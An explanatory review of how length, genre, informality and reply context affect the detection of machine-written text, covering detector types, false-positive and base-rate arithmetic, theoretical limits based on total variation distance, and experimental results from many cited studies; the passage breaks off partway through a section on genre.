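# How length, genre, informality and reply context affect the detection of AI-written text

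## What it means to detect machine-written text

Machine-text detection means deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and three tokens make up roughly two to two and a half English words. Universities use detection to check essays, platforms use it to look for fake accounts, and researchers use it to estimate how much of the web is now machine-written.

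Whether a text can be detected as machine-written depends on the text itself, but just as much on which model wrote it, which human writing it is compared with, and who is judging. Detectability therefore means how well a given observer can tell machine text from human text of the same kind, at a stated rate of false alarms.

*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much detection results depend on which model wrote the machine text and which human text it is compared with. A simple detector that scores text by its predictability ranked the output of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as more machine-like than human text in 78% of comparisons. For the smaller GPT-OSS-20B the figure was 3%, so the detector almost always ranked the human text as more machine-like. The paper also tests its own detector on 1,999 machine drafts that a model, a tool or a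 person had reworked to sound human. With 5% false alarms allowed, it caught 74% of these drafts when the comparison texts were untouched human writing, but 45% of the same drafts when the comparison texts were human drafts that an AI had edited.

### Readers, software and watermark tests

Human readers judge a text by its style, content and context, such as the thread it appears in or the profile of the account. Detector software computes a score from the words, usually with less context than a reader has. *Sem-Detect* (2026), a paper on machine-written peer reviews, points out that even robust trained detectors process only the target text, without the manuscript under review. A watermark test looks for a hidden statistical pattern that the model's operator put into the word choices during generation, so it needs the operator's cooperation and a key.

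Most detection software belongs to one of two families. Statistical detectors, also called zero-shot detectors, need no labelled examples. They rely on the fact that machine text tends to be more predictable to a language model than human text is. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko, 2024) explains this difference by the way models write. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks from the more likely ones, while people choose more freely.

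A statistical detector runs the finished text through a language model, usually a different one from the model that wrote it, and looks up the probability of each token in the text. It then averages the logarithms of these probabilities and compares the result with a threshold. A common form of this average is perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the perplexity is about 2.8. Replacing one of the 1/4 tokens with a surprising token of probability 1/100 raises the perplexity to about 6.3.

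Other detectors in the family average different quantities. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) lists several, including the rank of each word among the model's predictions and entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next words. Binoculars, a widely used detector, compares how unpredictable the text is under one model with how unpredictable a second model's predictions are under that same model. These refinements are useful because raw predictability depends on the subject as well as the writer, so a legal disclaimer is predictable whether a person or a machine wrote it.

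Tang and colleagues deal with this by scoring every token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the single token before it. The difference measures how much the earlier context adds to the token's probability. They subtract from it the average gain that the model's own predictions imply at that position, then add up the results across the document. The method depends on this subtraction, which, at the same scaling, raised the share of human–machine pairs ranked in the right order by 33 to 36 percentage points on three test collections.

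Trained detectors learn from texts labelled as human or machine. Developers typically take an existing language model and adjust it on many such examples until its output separates the two classes. They don't specify which features the detector should use, and they may not know which ones it ends up using. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) reports that such classifiers perform exceptionally well when the texts they classify closely resemble the training texts. A detector trained on essays may not work on restaurant reviews.

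### Error rates and base rates

Either kind of detector produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts the detector wrongly flags. The true-positive rate, or power, is the share of machine texts it correctly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. But the AUC averages over thresholds nobody would use, including ones that flag half of all human writers. In tests by Tang and colleagues, a detector called Lastde++ had nearly the same AUC on two collections, 0.685 and 0.684, but at a false-positive rate of 5% it caught 43% of machine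 texts in one and 12% in the other. For decisions about accusations or account removals, the true-positive rate at a low, fixed false-positive rate is more useful.

A detector's false-positive rate also depends on who wrote the texts, and it can differ greatly between groups of writers. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) contrasts two experiments. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them on average. Yang Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test, and reported that these separated human from AI writing almost perfectly and did not disadvantage non-native writers. The results do not conflict, because both the detectors and the essays were different.

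The practical remedy is to calibrate the threshold on human text of the same kind and length as the text to be judged. When Tang and colleagues set a threshold for 5% false positives on one English collection, it gave 7% false positives on another and 12% on Spanish texts.

How far a flag can be trusted depends on how common machine text is, as well as on the detector's error rates. If 2% of 1,000,000 posts are machine-written, there are 20,000 machine posts and 980,000 human ones. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% wrongly flags 9,800 of the human posts. If it catches 60% of the machine posts, it correctly flags 12,000, and 55% of all flags are right. If the posts are harder to classify and it catches only 20%, it correctly flags 4,000, and with the same 9,800 wrong flags, only 29% of all flags are right. A moderator who deleted every flagged post would then delete more than two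 human posts for each machine post.

How often a detector's flags are correct depends on how common machine-written essays are. In an example from Schnell, a detector correctly classifies 95% of human essays and 95% of machine essays. If 1% of the essays are machine-written, only 16% of its flags are correct, but if half are, 95% of its flags are correct. A readout such as "98% AI-generated" may therefore mean very little on its own. It could be a rescaled score or the share of sentences that look machine-like. To be a real probability, it would have to include an assumption about how common machine essays are.

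### The best that any detector could do

Better engineering can improve a detector only up to a point, and total variation distance (TV) sets that point. Imagine a list of every possible text, with two probabilities beside each: the chance that the human source produces it and the chance that the machine source does. Take the difference between the two for every text, ignore the sign, add up the differences and halve the sum:

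TV = ½ Σ |P_human(x) − P_machine(x)|

Total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the two sources are identical and 1 when no text could come from both.

Schnell derives the best possible error from this in a few steps. Suppose that each source supplies half of the texts and that the detector has both sets of probabilities exactly. Its best policy is to name whichever source is more likely to have produced the text at hand. It is wrong whenever the less likely source was the true one, so each text adds half of the smaller probability to the error rate. Summed over all texts, this comes to

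lowest possible error = (1 − TV) / 2.

Suppose a post can receive only three different replies. People write them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a machine writes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. TV is then 0.3, and even the ideal detector gets 35% of replies wrong, because the reply contains no further information about who wrote it.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a related ceiling on the AUC:

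AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.68. An AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least about 0.55. The true-positive rate can never exceed the false-positive rate by more than TV, so catching 90% of machine texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The bound only gives the consequence of a small TV. Whether TV is small for a given model and kind of human writing is an empirical question. Some readers have nonetheless taken the bound as proof that detection is hopeless. *Beyond Detection* (2026), on AI writing in education, cites it under a heading about the impossibility of perfect detection and concludes that no reliable open-source solution exists. That conclusion may be true, but the bound cannot establish it.

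Sadasivan and colleagues reached their pessimistic forecast by also assuming that more advanced models imitate human text more closely and so shrink TV. They acknowledged that this assumption is very hard to test because nobody can list all possible texts. They checked it on artificial sequences three tokens long and on the GPT-2 models of 2019, for which they merged the vocabulary into five groups of tokens. In both cases, estimated TV fell as the models grew. Merging tokens can hide differences but not create them, so the GPT-2 figures estimate only a lower limit on the real distance, and a fall in that limit does not show that the distance itself is falling. Modern chatbots are also trained to follow instructions and please human raters, and it is far from obvious that this training brings their prose closer to human writing.

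A working detector sets a lower bound on TV, because its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate cannot exceed TV. On a collection called HART, the detector of Tang and colleagues caught 93% of unedited machine texts at a 5% false-positive rate, which implies a TV of at least about 0.88 for those sources, sampling error aside. A detector's failure does not set an upper bound. On another of their collections, GEN, the simple predictability score had an AUC of 0.43, worse than guessing, but the new method reached 0.94 on the same texts, so the human and machine texts did differ in ways the simple score missed.

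TV also depends on the length of the text. Adding text to a passage can add evidence about its source but can't remove any, so the TV between two sources may be small for a sentence and large for a page.

Theoretical work from 2026 makes the limits of detection more precise but does not show that detection is impossible in general. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, consider machine text in which an editor replaces some share of the tokens, and find the exact boundary between shares that still allow detection and shares that can prevent it. The boundary depends on how strongly the model favours any token compared with the human writer whose habits are nearest to its own. If the model is at most 1.25 times as likely as that writer to use any token, replacing 20% of the tokens in the right way makes the two indistinguishable at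 every length. If the largest ratio is 10, it takes 90%. Below the boundary, there are tests whose errors shrink towards zero as the text grows. The proof treats writing as a process with a limited memory and requires that human and machine could each use any token the other could, so the boundary shows which factors matter but does not give a figure that can be looked up for a real model. Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026), in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, prove under strong assumptions that repeated rewriting guided by human samples can bring TV close to zero, but they report no experiments.

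The formulas above assume one known distribution of human writing. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) instead considers a group of writers whose individual habits the examiner does not know, and reaches a more troubling result for everyday use. If a detector must keep its false-positive rate below 1% for every writer, its true-positive rate cannot exceed 1% plus the TV distance between the machine and the most machine-like writer. If that distance is 0.05, the detector catches at most 6% of machine-written texts. Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. The argument holds even if models never improve further. It applies to judging a single text by an unknown author, and having several texts known to be by the same person changes the problem.

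### Prevalence, harm and the four factors

How well observers can detect machine text and how much of it exists are separate questions, and a raw count of flags is not enough to answer either. In the example of the million posts, the detector flags 2.18% of posts when it catches 60% of the machine text and 1.38% when it catches 20%, although the true share is 2% both times. An analyst who knows the error rates can recover the true share by subtracting the false-positive rate (1%) from the flagged share and dividing by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. In the first case, (2.18 − 1) / (60 − 1) gives 2%.

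Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million web pages. They estimated the detectors' errors from labelled texts and from pages collected before 2022, when machine text was rare, and let the errors vary with language, length and type of site. They estimated that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

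Harm is separate from both. A crude scam can cost its victims money even if any detector would flag it, and an undetectable machine-written birthday message hurts no one. Schnell similarly separates four claims in an accusation: that a text resembles machine output, that a machine produced it, that a particular person used the machine, and that doing so broke a rule. Each claim needs evidence beyond that for the one before.

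Detectability depends on the model, its settings, the language and later editing, among other things. It also depends on four factors related to the kind of text. Length is the number of tokens available to the observer. Genre is a category of text with its own purpose and conventions, such as news, reviews or poems. Informality covers slang, typos, fragments, emoji and the habits of a platform, and can vary within one genre. Reply context is the earlier messages that a text answers and that people read alongside it.

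The effects of length, genre, informality and reply context are hard to separate because the four tend to occur together. A comment under a video is short, casual and often a reply, while a newspaper article is long, edited and stands alone. If a detector does worse on comments than on articles, any of the four could be responsible. Tang and colleagues separated length from genre by cutting the same documents to different lengths, and by comparing subject areas only among passages of 300 to 500 tokens. But they didn't test naturally short texts, and a complete 64-token post is not the same as the first 64 tokens of an essay. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excludes anything as short as a typical comment.

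## Text length and the amount of evidence

Most statistical detectors compute a number for each token and average them, and this average is less reliable when there are fewer tokens. One surprising word can shift the average of a ten-token comment a lot, but it hardly changes the average of a 300-word essay. As texts get shorter, the scores of both human and machine texts therefore spread out, and the two groups overlap more.

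Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, turn this into two formulas. Suppose the per-token number has a mean of μ₀ in human text and a standard deviation of σ₀, which measures how far single tokens typically stray from the mean. If tokens were independent of each other, the average of n tokens would have a standard deviation of σ₀/√n. Neighbouring tokens depend on each other, however, so n tokens carry less information than n separate draws would. Janga and Zhan allow for this with a factor ρ between 0 and 1, which treats n tokens as ρn independent ones:

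standard deviation of the score = σ₀ / √(ρn).

Halving the noise therefore takes four times as much text. In their simulated example, σ₀ is 1, ρ is about 0.54, and machine tokens score 0.25 higher than human tokens on average. This gap stays the same as texts get shorter, but the noise grows. The gap is 2.6 times the standard deviation of the score at 200 tokens, 1.3 times at 50, and 0.6 times at 10.

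### Using a long-text threshold on short text

The first formula gives the false-positive rate when someone sets a threshold on long texts and then uses it on short ones. Suppose the threshold gives 1% false positives on human texts of 200 tokens. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold is 2.326 standard deviations above the mean score of human texts. At 50 tokens the standard deviation is twice as large, so the same threshold is only 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, and 12.2% of human texts exceed it.

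In general, for a threshold set at length n₀ and used at length n,

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(z √(n/n₀)).

Here z is the threshold's distance from the human mean at the original length, in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. A rate of 1% at 200 tokens becomes 5.0% at 100 tokens, 12.2% at 50 and 30.1% at 10. The factor ρ cancels out, so only the ratio of the two lengths matters. A threshold set on 2,000-token documents would do as badly at 500 tokens as one set on 200-token passages does at 50.

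This version of the formula assumes that human text has the same mean score at every length. If the mean varies with length, the expression inside Φ gains a second term, √(ρn) × (μ₀(n₀) − μ₀(n)) / σ₀. When short human texts score lower on average than long ones, this term is positive and reduces the false-positive rate, sometimes below its original level.

A threshold set on long texts can also make a detector seem far better at detecting short machine texts than it is. In the simulation, the threshold set on 200-token texts caught 52.5% of machine texts at 10 tokens, not much less than the roughly 60% it caught at 200, but it also flagged 29.5% of the 10-token human texts. When the threshold was reset to hold false positives at 1% on 10-token texts, the detector caught only 4.3% of the machine texts.

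### The minimum length for a chosen power

The second formula gives the number of tokens a detector needs to catch a chosen share of machine texts. Let machine tokens have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁. The threshold has to lie far enough above the human mean to keep false positives down to the chosen rate, a distance of z_α standard deviations of the human score. The machine mean has to lie far enough above the threshold for the chosen share of machine texts to exceed it, a distance of z_β standard deviations of the machine score. The gap between the two means must cover both distances:

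μ₁ − μ₀ ≥ (z_α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / √(ρn).

Solving for n gives the minimum length:

n ≥ (1/ρ) × [(z_α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀)]².

In the simulated example, both standard deviations are 1 and the gap is 0.25. For 1% false positives, z_α is 2.326, and for a true-positive rate of 80%, z_β is 0.842. Their sum, 3.168, divided by 0.25 is 12.67. Squaring that gives about 161, and dividing by ρ gives 298 tokens, or roughly 200 to 250 English words. The shortest simulated length that reached 80% was 300 tokens. This agreement confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real detectors, because Janga and Zhan generated the simulated scores using the formula's assumptions.

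Allowing 5% false positives would cut the requirement to about 184 tokens. Halving the gap between human and machine tokens to 0.125 would raise it to about 1,190, because the formula squares the gap. Detecting a model that imitates people somewhat better can therefore take much more text, and adjusting the threshold cannot make up for a small gap.

### Three detectors from 10 to 200 tokens

Janga and Zhan then tested three statistical detectors on real text. Log-likelihood averages the tokens' log-probabilities, and log-rank averages the logarithms of the tokens' ranks. Both used GPT-2 as the scoring model. The third detector, Binoculars, used a pair of Falcon models from 2023. The human texts were Wikipedia articles, news items and Amazon reviews from before the public release of chatbots. Two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrote machine passages on the same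 topics.

The researchers cut every passage to its first 10, 20, 30, 50, 100 or 200 tokens. They set a separate threshold for each length, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate, and also tried the 200-token threshold at every length. The table gives the share of machine texts caught with the separate thresholds, followed by the false-positive rates with the 200-token threshold.

| Tokens | Log-likelihood, caught | Log-rank, caught | Binoculars, caught | Log-likelihood, false positives with 200-token threshold | Binoculars, false positives with 200-token threshold |
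|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 2.9% | 10.5% | 1.0% | 29.4% |
| 20 | 5.1% | 4.6% | 13.0% | 1.3% | 24.0% |
| 30 | 9.7% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 2.0% | 21.9% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 9.4% | 21.6% | 3.5% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 21.1% | 29.3% | 3.4% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 37.0% | 59.1% | 5.8% | 6.8% |

At 10 tokens, log-likelihood and log-rank did no better than flagging 5% of texts at random. Detection power rose gradually as texts got longer, but even at 200 tokens the best detector missed two in five machine texts.

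The 200-token threshold produced opposite errors in log-likelihood and Binoculars because their average scores respond differently to length. GPT-2 has almost no context for the first words of a passage, so it predicts them poorly whoever wrote them. The average log-probability of human text was −3.46 at 200 tokens and −5.48 at 10. Log-likelihood treats high predictability as a sign of machine writing, so short human texts looked more human than long ones and rarely crossed the threshold. But the average for machine text also fell, from −3.00 to −5.35, so the detector missed nearly all machine text at 10 tokens.

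The Binoculars score is a ratio of two measures of unpredictability. Missing context raises both, and the average score of human text stayed at 0.899 at every length. Only the noise grew as texts got shorter, which matches the assumption behind the simpler version of the formula. That version predicts a false positive rate of 36% at 10 tokens, and the measured rate was 29.4%.

The formula fit less well at other lengths. For Binoculars at 100 tokens, it gives 12.2%, but Janga and Zhan measured 19.1%. Part of the reason may be that the mix of texts changed with length. News supplied a third of the human passages at the shorter lengths but only 2.5% at 200 tokens, because few news items were that long. This change may also help explain why Binoculars caught 29% of machine texts at 100 tokens and 59% at 200, since it did much better on reviews than on news. Within each collection, longer texts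 were still easier to detect. Between 50 and 200 tokens, the share caught rose from 10.5% to 33.8% for Wikipedia topics and from 41.4% to 85.4% for reviews.

The minimum-length formula is harder to apply to these detectors because it requires means and standard deviations that stay the same at every length. For a true-positive rate of 80% at 5% false positives, it gives about 1,100 tokens using the log-likelihood scores measured at 200 tokens, and about 6,000 using those measured at 10 tokens. Janga and Zhan tested nothing longer than 200 tokens, so both figures are extrapolations.

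### Trained detectors on very short text

Other detectors have done far better with even less text. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran texts through the open model Llama-3-8B and recorded its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, at the last token. They then fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of these numbers. On excerpts of 25 characters, or about four or five words, a probe that averaged over the model's layers had an AUC of 0.85, and RoBERTa, an older language model that they retrained as a detector, had an AUC of 0.87. The probe's AUC was 0.91 at 100 characters and 0.99 at 200.

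Some of the contrast with Janga and Zhan comes from the use of different metrics. If human and machine scores both follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to detecting about 43% of machine texts at a 5% false positive rate and about 20% at a 1% rate. Under the same assumption, the 10.5% that Binoculars detected at 10 tokens corresponds to an AUC of about 0.61. The probes do much better on either metric, so the difference in metrics doesn't explain the whole gap.

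Training on the same kind of text probably explains much of the rest. Quaremba and colleagues trained and tested a separate probe for each length on one collection of scientific abstracts and machine-written counterparts. Abstracts often open with stock phrases, and a classifier can learn which ones a given set of models uses most. A detector without such training has to rely on general predictability, which is hard to measure from four or five words. The probes did transfer well to unfamiliar subject areas on full-length texts, with an average AUC of 0.98 on abstracts after training on other genres. Quaremba and colleagues did not repeat that test on short excerpts, where it would matter most.

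A trained detector can perform much worse on short essays from a model it was not trained on, though the size of the drop depends on the detector. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, trained several detectors on ChatGPT essays and tested them on texts of at most 64 words from six models. One detector based on RoBERTa had an AUC of 0.90 on ChatGPT's essays but 0.65 on those from Anthropic's Claude, although length and genre were the same. RADAR, a detector whose developers had trained it against a program that paraphrases machine text, dropped only from 0.99 to 0.93.

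Knowing which model generated the machine text can help detection even without training. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* scored texts with the same model that had generated the machine examples.

This 2025 paper found that performance on news and stories levelled off after only 20 to 30 tokens. Janga and Zhan had to score Llama and Mistral texts with GPT-2 and Falcon, which is closer to the position of someone who doesn't know which model, if any, wrote an anonymous comment.

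In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, Gehring and Paaßen (2025) shortened essays of about 300 words to at most 250, 200, 150, 100 and 50 words, always cutting at the end of a sentence. All four detectors they tested, two statistical and two trained, got worse as the essays got shorter. Ghostbuster, a trained detector that combines token probabilities with hand-built features, declined most. A RoBERTa classifier declined least and did best on the shortest texts, but its performance on them was still very limited.

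Two features of this experiment made it harder than the test on abstracts. Gehring and Paaßen always tested the RoBERTa classifier on a different essay collection from the one they had trained it on. They also counted human essays that an AI had corrected or rewritten as acceptable, so the detectors had to separate these from essays that a model had composed. At full length and 5% false positives, RoBERTa detected 91% of unacceptable essays when any AI help broke the rules, but 39% when the rules allowed AI revision. The weak results at 50 words therefore reflect both the short length and the difficulty of the task.

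The evidence also conflicts on whether trained or statistical detectors work better on short text. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025), the trained detector's performance depended more on length, while the statistical detector's stayed fairly steady. But that comparison relied on differences in how much each model happened to write, so the short and long texts could also differ in other ways. Gehring and Paaßen compared longer and shorter versions of the same essays, which isolates the effect of length better.

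The length of the training texts also seems to matter. In the *DetectRL* benchmark, Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on texts of 160 to 180 words and tested them at other lengths. As the test texts grew, the trained classifiers improved rapidly up to the training length and then declined slightly, while the statistical detectors kept improving. The models in that benchmark are now long out of date, but the pattern helps explain why probes trained on 25-character excerpts can do well on excerpts of the same length.

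These experiments suggest that the gap is mainly due to familiarity with the source and the kind of text, with the metric and the genre adding to it. None of them varies these factors one at a time on very short text. A direct test would be to train a probe on short abstracts from one model, apply it to short comments from another, and report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

### Length as a clue in itself

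A detector can appear to recognise machine writing when it has partly learned to recognise length. *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026) compared students' answers to coursework questions with answers from language models. The models' written reflections averaged between 1,578 and 2,329 characters, against 440 for the students. Their short answers averaged 204 to 306 characters, against 92. A rule that flagged every long answer would have done well on this collection, but it would miss a model's answer if the model had been asked for only one sentence.

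Detectors can also learn to associate short text with machine writing. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, trained detectors on Kazakh text in which the machine passages were shorter than the human ones, with a median of 153 words against 175. Only 0.5% of the human passages had fewer than 120 words, compared with 18.5% of the machine passages. At its default threshold, one of the detectors flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages as machine-written, but 24.4% of human passages cut to their first 50 words. Ozaman attributes this increase partly to the difference in length between the human and machine passages used for training.

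This detector separated human from machine text almost perfectly even among passages of 120 to 220 words, so it had learned more than length. A stricter threshold lowered the false-positive rate on the 50-word excerpts to 1.0%. The errors came from both the training data and a badly placed threshold.

Ozaman also tested detectors already trained on English, and shortening the human texts raised the error rate of one and lowered that of another. Fakespot flagged 25.5% of full passages and 87.6% of 50-word excerpts as AI-written, while TMR flagged 81.4% of full passages and 14.2% of excerpts. Neither detector was built for Kazakh, so these figures can't be used to estimate their error rates in English. They do show that we can't assume whether a given detector will flag short texts too often or too rarely.

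Text length can affect a detector's results through formatting. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) examined the errors of a classifier that used features such as paragraph count and sentence length. Human texts that it wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for those it classified correctly. The flagged texts also had a median of one paragraph, compared with 17 for the others, and paragraph count was the classifier's most influential feature. Short human texts may therefore have looked machine-written mainly because they had few paragraph breaks. The classifier also performed poorly on human texts overall, wrongly flagging 2,753 of the 3,720 in the test.

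Researchers can remove length as a clue by matching the lengths of human and machine texts. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) does this for its two collections of paired human and machine answers, and *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trims each human–machine pair to the same number of tokens. Matching makes a comparison fairer but not representative of short writing. Before trimming, the second paper discards human documents of fewer than 200 words from most of its collections, which excludes nearly everything that resembles a comment or a chat message.

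### Equal lengths, unequal evidence

Two texts of the same length can contain very different amounts of evidence. In the minimum-length formula, the number of tokens needed depends on the gap between human and machine tokens. If the gap is twice as large in one kind of text as in another, 75 tokens of the first provide as much evidence as 300 of the second. A long legal notice in standard wording may therefore provide less evidence of whether a person or a machine wrote it than a short, distinctive anecdote.

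Wu, Cheung and colleagues derive a similar result for whole sentences. Machine text contains some sentences that a person could equally well have written, such as "Thank you for your letter", and they treat these as human-written. If such sentences make up a share α of a machine text, and sentences are independent, the number of sentences that even the best detector needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − α)². When half of the sentences are of this kind, the detector needs four times as many as when none are.

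Their experiments support the idea that detection depends on which passages a detector reads as well as on how much text it has. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a detector caught an average of 54.6% of machine essays. When the researchers removed passages at random, it caught 50.8%. When they removed the passages that the detector rated as most human-like and retrained it on the rest, it caught 60.4%. Some of that gain may come from the retraining, but shortening alone did not help, since random cuts lowered the detection rate.

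The paper on training-free attribution also found that the amount of text needed depends on genre. Its method needed 20 to 30 tokens for news and stories, but 50 to 100 for factual answers, where people and models often write nearly the same thing. Length is therefore a good guide to the amount of evidence only when comparing texts of the same genre.

### Minimum lengths and abstention

Many short texts don't contain enough evidence for a verdict, and a detector can be designed to withhold one in such cases. Pudasaini and colleagues recommend a minimum length because they found that the most common length was 34 words among the texts their classifier wrongly flagged as AI-written, and 14 words among the AI-written texts it missed. They also cite figures from Turnitin, a commercial detector that many universities use. The company reports a false-positive rate below 1% for whole documents and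 below 4% for single sentences.

Janga and Zhan propose a rule that bases the minimum text length on a detector's measured performance. The first step is to calibrate the detector separately for each length. The operator collects human passages about as long as the text being tested and flags the text only if its score ranks among the most machine-like 5% of scores for those passages. Ranking avoids assuming that scores follow a bell curve, which fits Binoculars badly. Across 300 random splits of the data, this procedure gave an average false-positive rate between 4.93% and 5.02% for every detector at every length.

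The procedure needs a fair amount of human text in narrow length bands. A threshold for 1% false positives requires at least 99 human passages per band. With 100 passages and a target of 5%, the actual rate for log-likelihood at 50 tokens varied from about 2% to 10%, depending on which passages the researchers drew. With 1,000 passages, it stayed between about 4% and 6%. A single band from 10 to 100 tokens was too wide, with Binoculars wrongly flagging 10.6% of human passages at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100.

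Calibration can limit how often a detector flags human text, but it doesn't make the detector better at telling human and machine text apart. On 50-token texts, with a false positive rate of 5%, Binoculars detected 21.6% of machine texts. If 2% of posts were machine-written, only about 8% of the posts it flagged would be machine-written.

The second step is therefore to decide whether to give verdicts for texts of each length. The operator chooses the lowest acceptable true-positive rate and measures the detector's actual rate on known machine texts of each length. If even the upper end of the plausible range for that rate is below the minimum, the software returns "not enough text" for every text of that length. This decision depends on a text's length, not its score, so it does not change the false-positive rate among the remaining texts.

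With a minimum of 80%, none of the three detectors would have given a verdict at any length up to 200 tokens. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars would have given one, and only at 200 tokens. With a minimum of 30%, all three would have given verdicts at 200 tokens and none at shorter lengths. The right minimum depends on the use. A platform that is only choosing accounts for closer inspection can accept a lower minimum than a university considering a misconduct charge. The platform can also pool many short messages from one account.

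False positive rates also vary by genre, so a minimum length and threshold that keep them low for one genre can fail to do so for another. At 50 tokens, Janga and Zhan's log-likelihood threshold wrongly flagged close to 5% of all human passages, but 13.2% of Wikipedia articles and 0.8% of news.

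## Differences between genres

Genre can affect detectability in three ways, even when length stays the same. In some genres people already write predictably, which leaves little room for a model's text to differ from theirs. A model's default style may also be closer to the conventions of some genres than others. Finally, a detector may not have been trained on the genre.

### Predictable genres

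A contract leaves its writer few choices of wording. After "this agreement shall be governed by the laws of", a lawyer and a language model will both name a jurisdiction, and most of the surrounding words are standard too. A personal essay could continue in many directions after almost any word.

Suppose a detector counts how often a writer uses the word that a language model ranks first. As an invented example, say that people use this word 95% of the time in contracts and machines 98%, while in personal essays people use it 30% of the time and machines 60%. If each word is an independent choice, the minimum-length formula gives about 430 words for a contract and about 24 for an essay, at a true-positive rate of 80% and 1% false positives. A threshold from one genre can also fail in another. In this example, people writing contracts use the top-ranked word far more often than machines writing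 essays, so a threshold set on essays would flag nearly every contract, including those written by people.

Garland makes a similar argument about coursework. A 500-word summary of a set article restricts what both students and a model write, so their texts overlap more. When the task is a reflection on personal experience, students' texts vary more and most of them differ more from the model's. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026) treats academic prose by second-language writers as a distinct kind of writing whose recurring features make it predictable. Neither work measures the size of these effects.

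### Model style and genre conventions

Linguists use the term register for the kind of language that suits a situation, such as news reporting or a chat between friends. A standard way to compare registers is Douglas Biber's multidimensional analysis, which counts many grammatical features in each text and identifies groups of features that tend to occur together, such as past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns in stories. Each group forms a scale on which researchers can place human and machine texts.

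Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, applied this method to 16 models in English and Czech. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) summarises the results. All the models differed from human writers, but some of the differences varied by genre, so there is no single "AI language". The models matched human writing more closely in how narrative a text was than in how much it left readers to work out what it referred to. Base models, which developers train only to continue text, generally matched human genres better than instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests.

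In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) also found that instruction-tuned models don't follow genre conventions. GPT-4o and Llama 3 leaned towards dense, academic prose even when the prompt was fiction or a TV script.

The gap in reading level between human and AI text can vary with both genre and model. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports the Flesch–Kincaid grade of its test texts, which uses sentence and word length to estimate roughly how many years of schooling a reader needs. Human Amazon reviews averaged grade 7.4, while those by Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 14.1. The résumé averages were much closer, at 19.6 for humans and 18.9 for Claude. Gemini 2.0 Flash was instead closer to the human average on reviews, at 2.2 grades above it, than on résumés, at 5.9 grades below it.

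*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found the same kind of reversal across a wider set of linguistic features. It compared seven instruction-tuned models with human writers in five registers, and the models' ranking changed between registers. A model that is hard to detect in one genre may therefore be easy to detect in another.

Models also differ from people in how much their texts vary. *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts* compared 11 models with human writers in eight domains and found more stylistic variation among the human texts. In news writing, *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* found that newer, instruction-tuned models used a narrower range of grammar and vocabulary than older models without such training. Detectors can learn the difference in variation between human and model texts, although giving a model examples of a particular style in the prompt can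 reduce it.

### Detectors outside their training genres

Trained detectors often do worse on genres missing from their training data, but how much worse varies widely. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) used ten collections of human text and continuations written by 30 models. Its classifiers relied on 284 linguistic features, such as parts of speech and variety of vocabulary. For each collection, the study compared a classifier trained on that collection with one trained on the other nine, using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to the human and machine classes.

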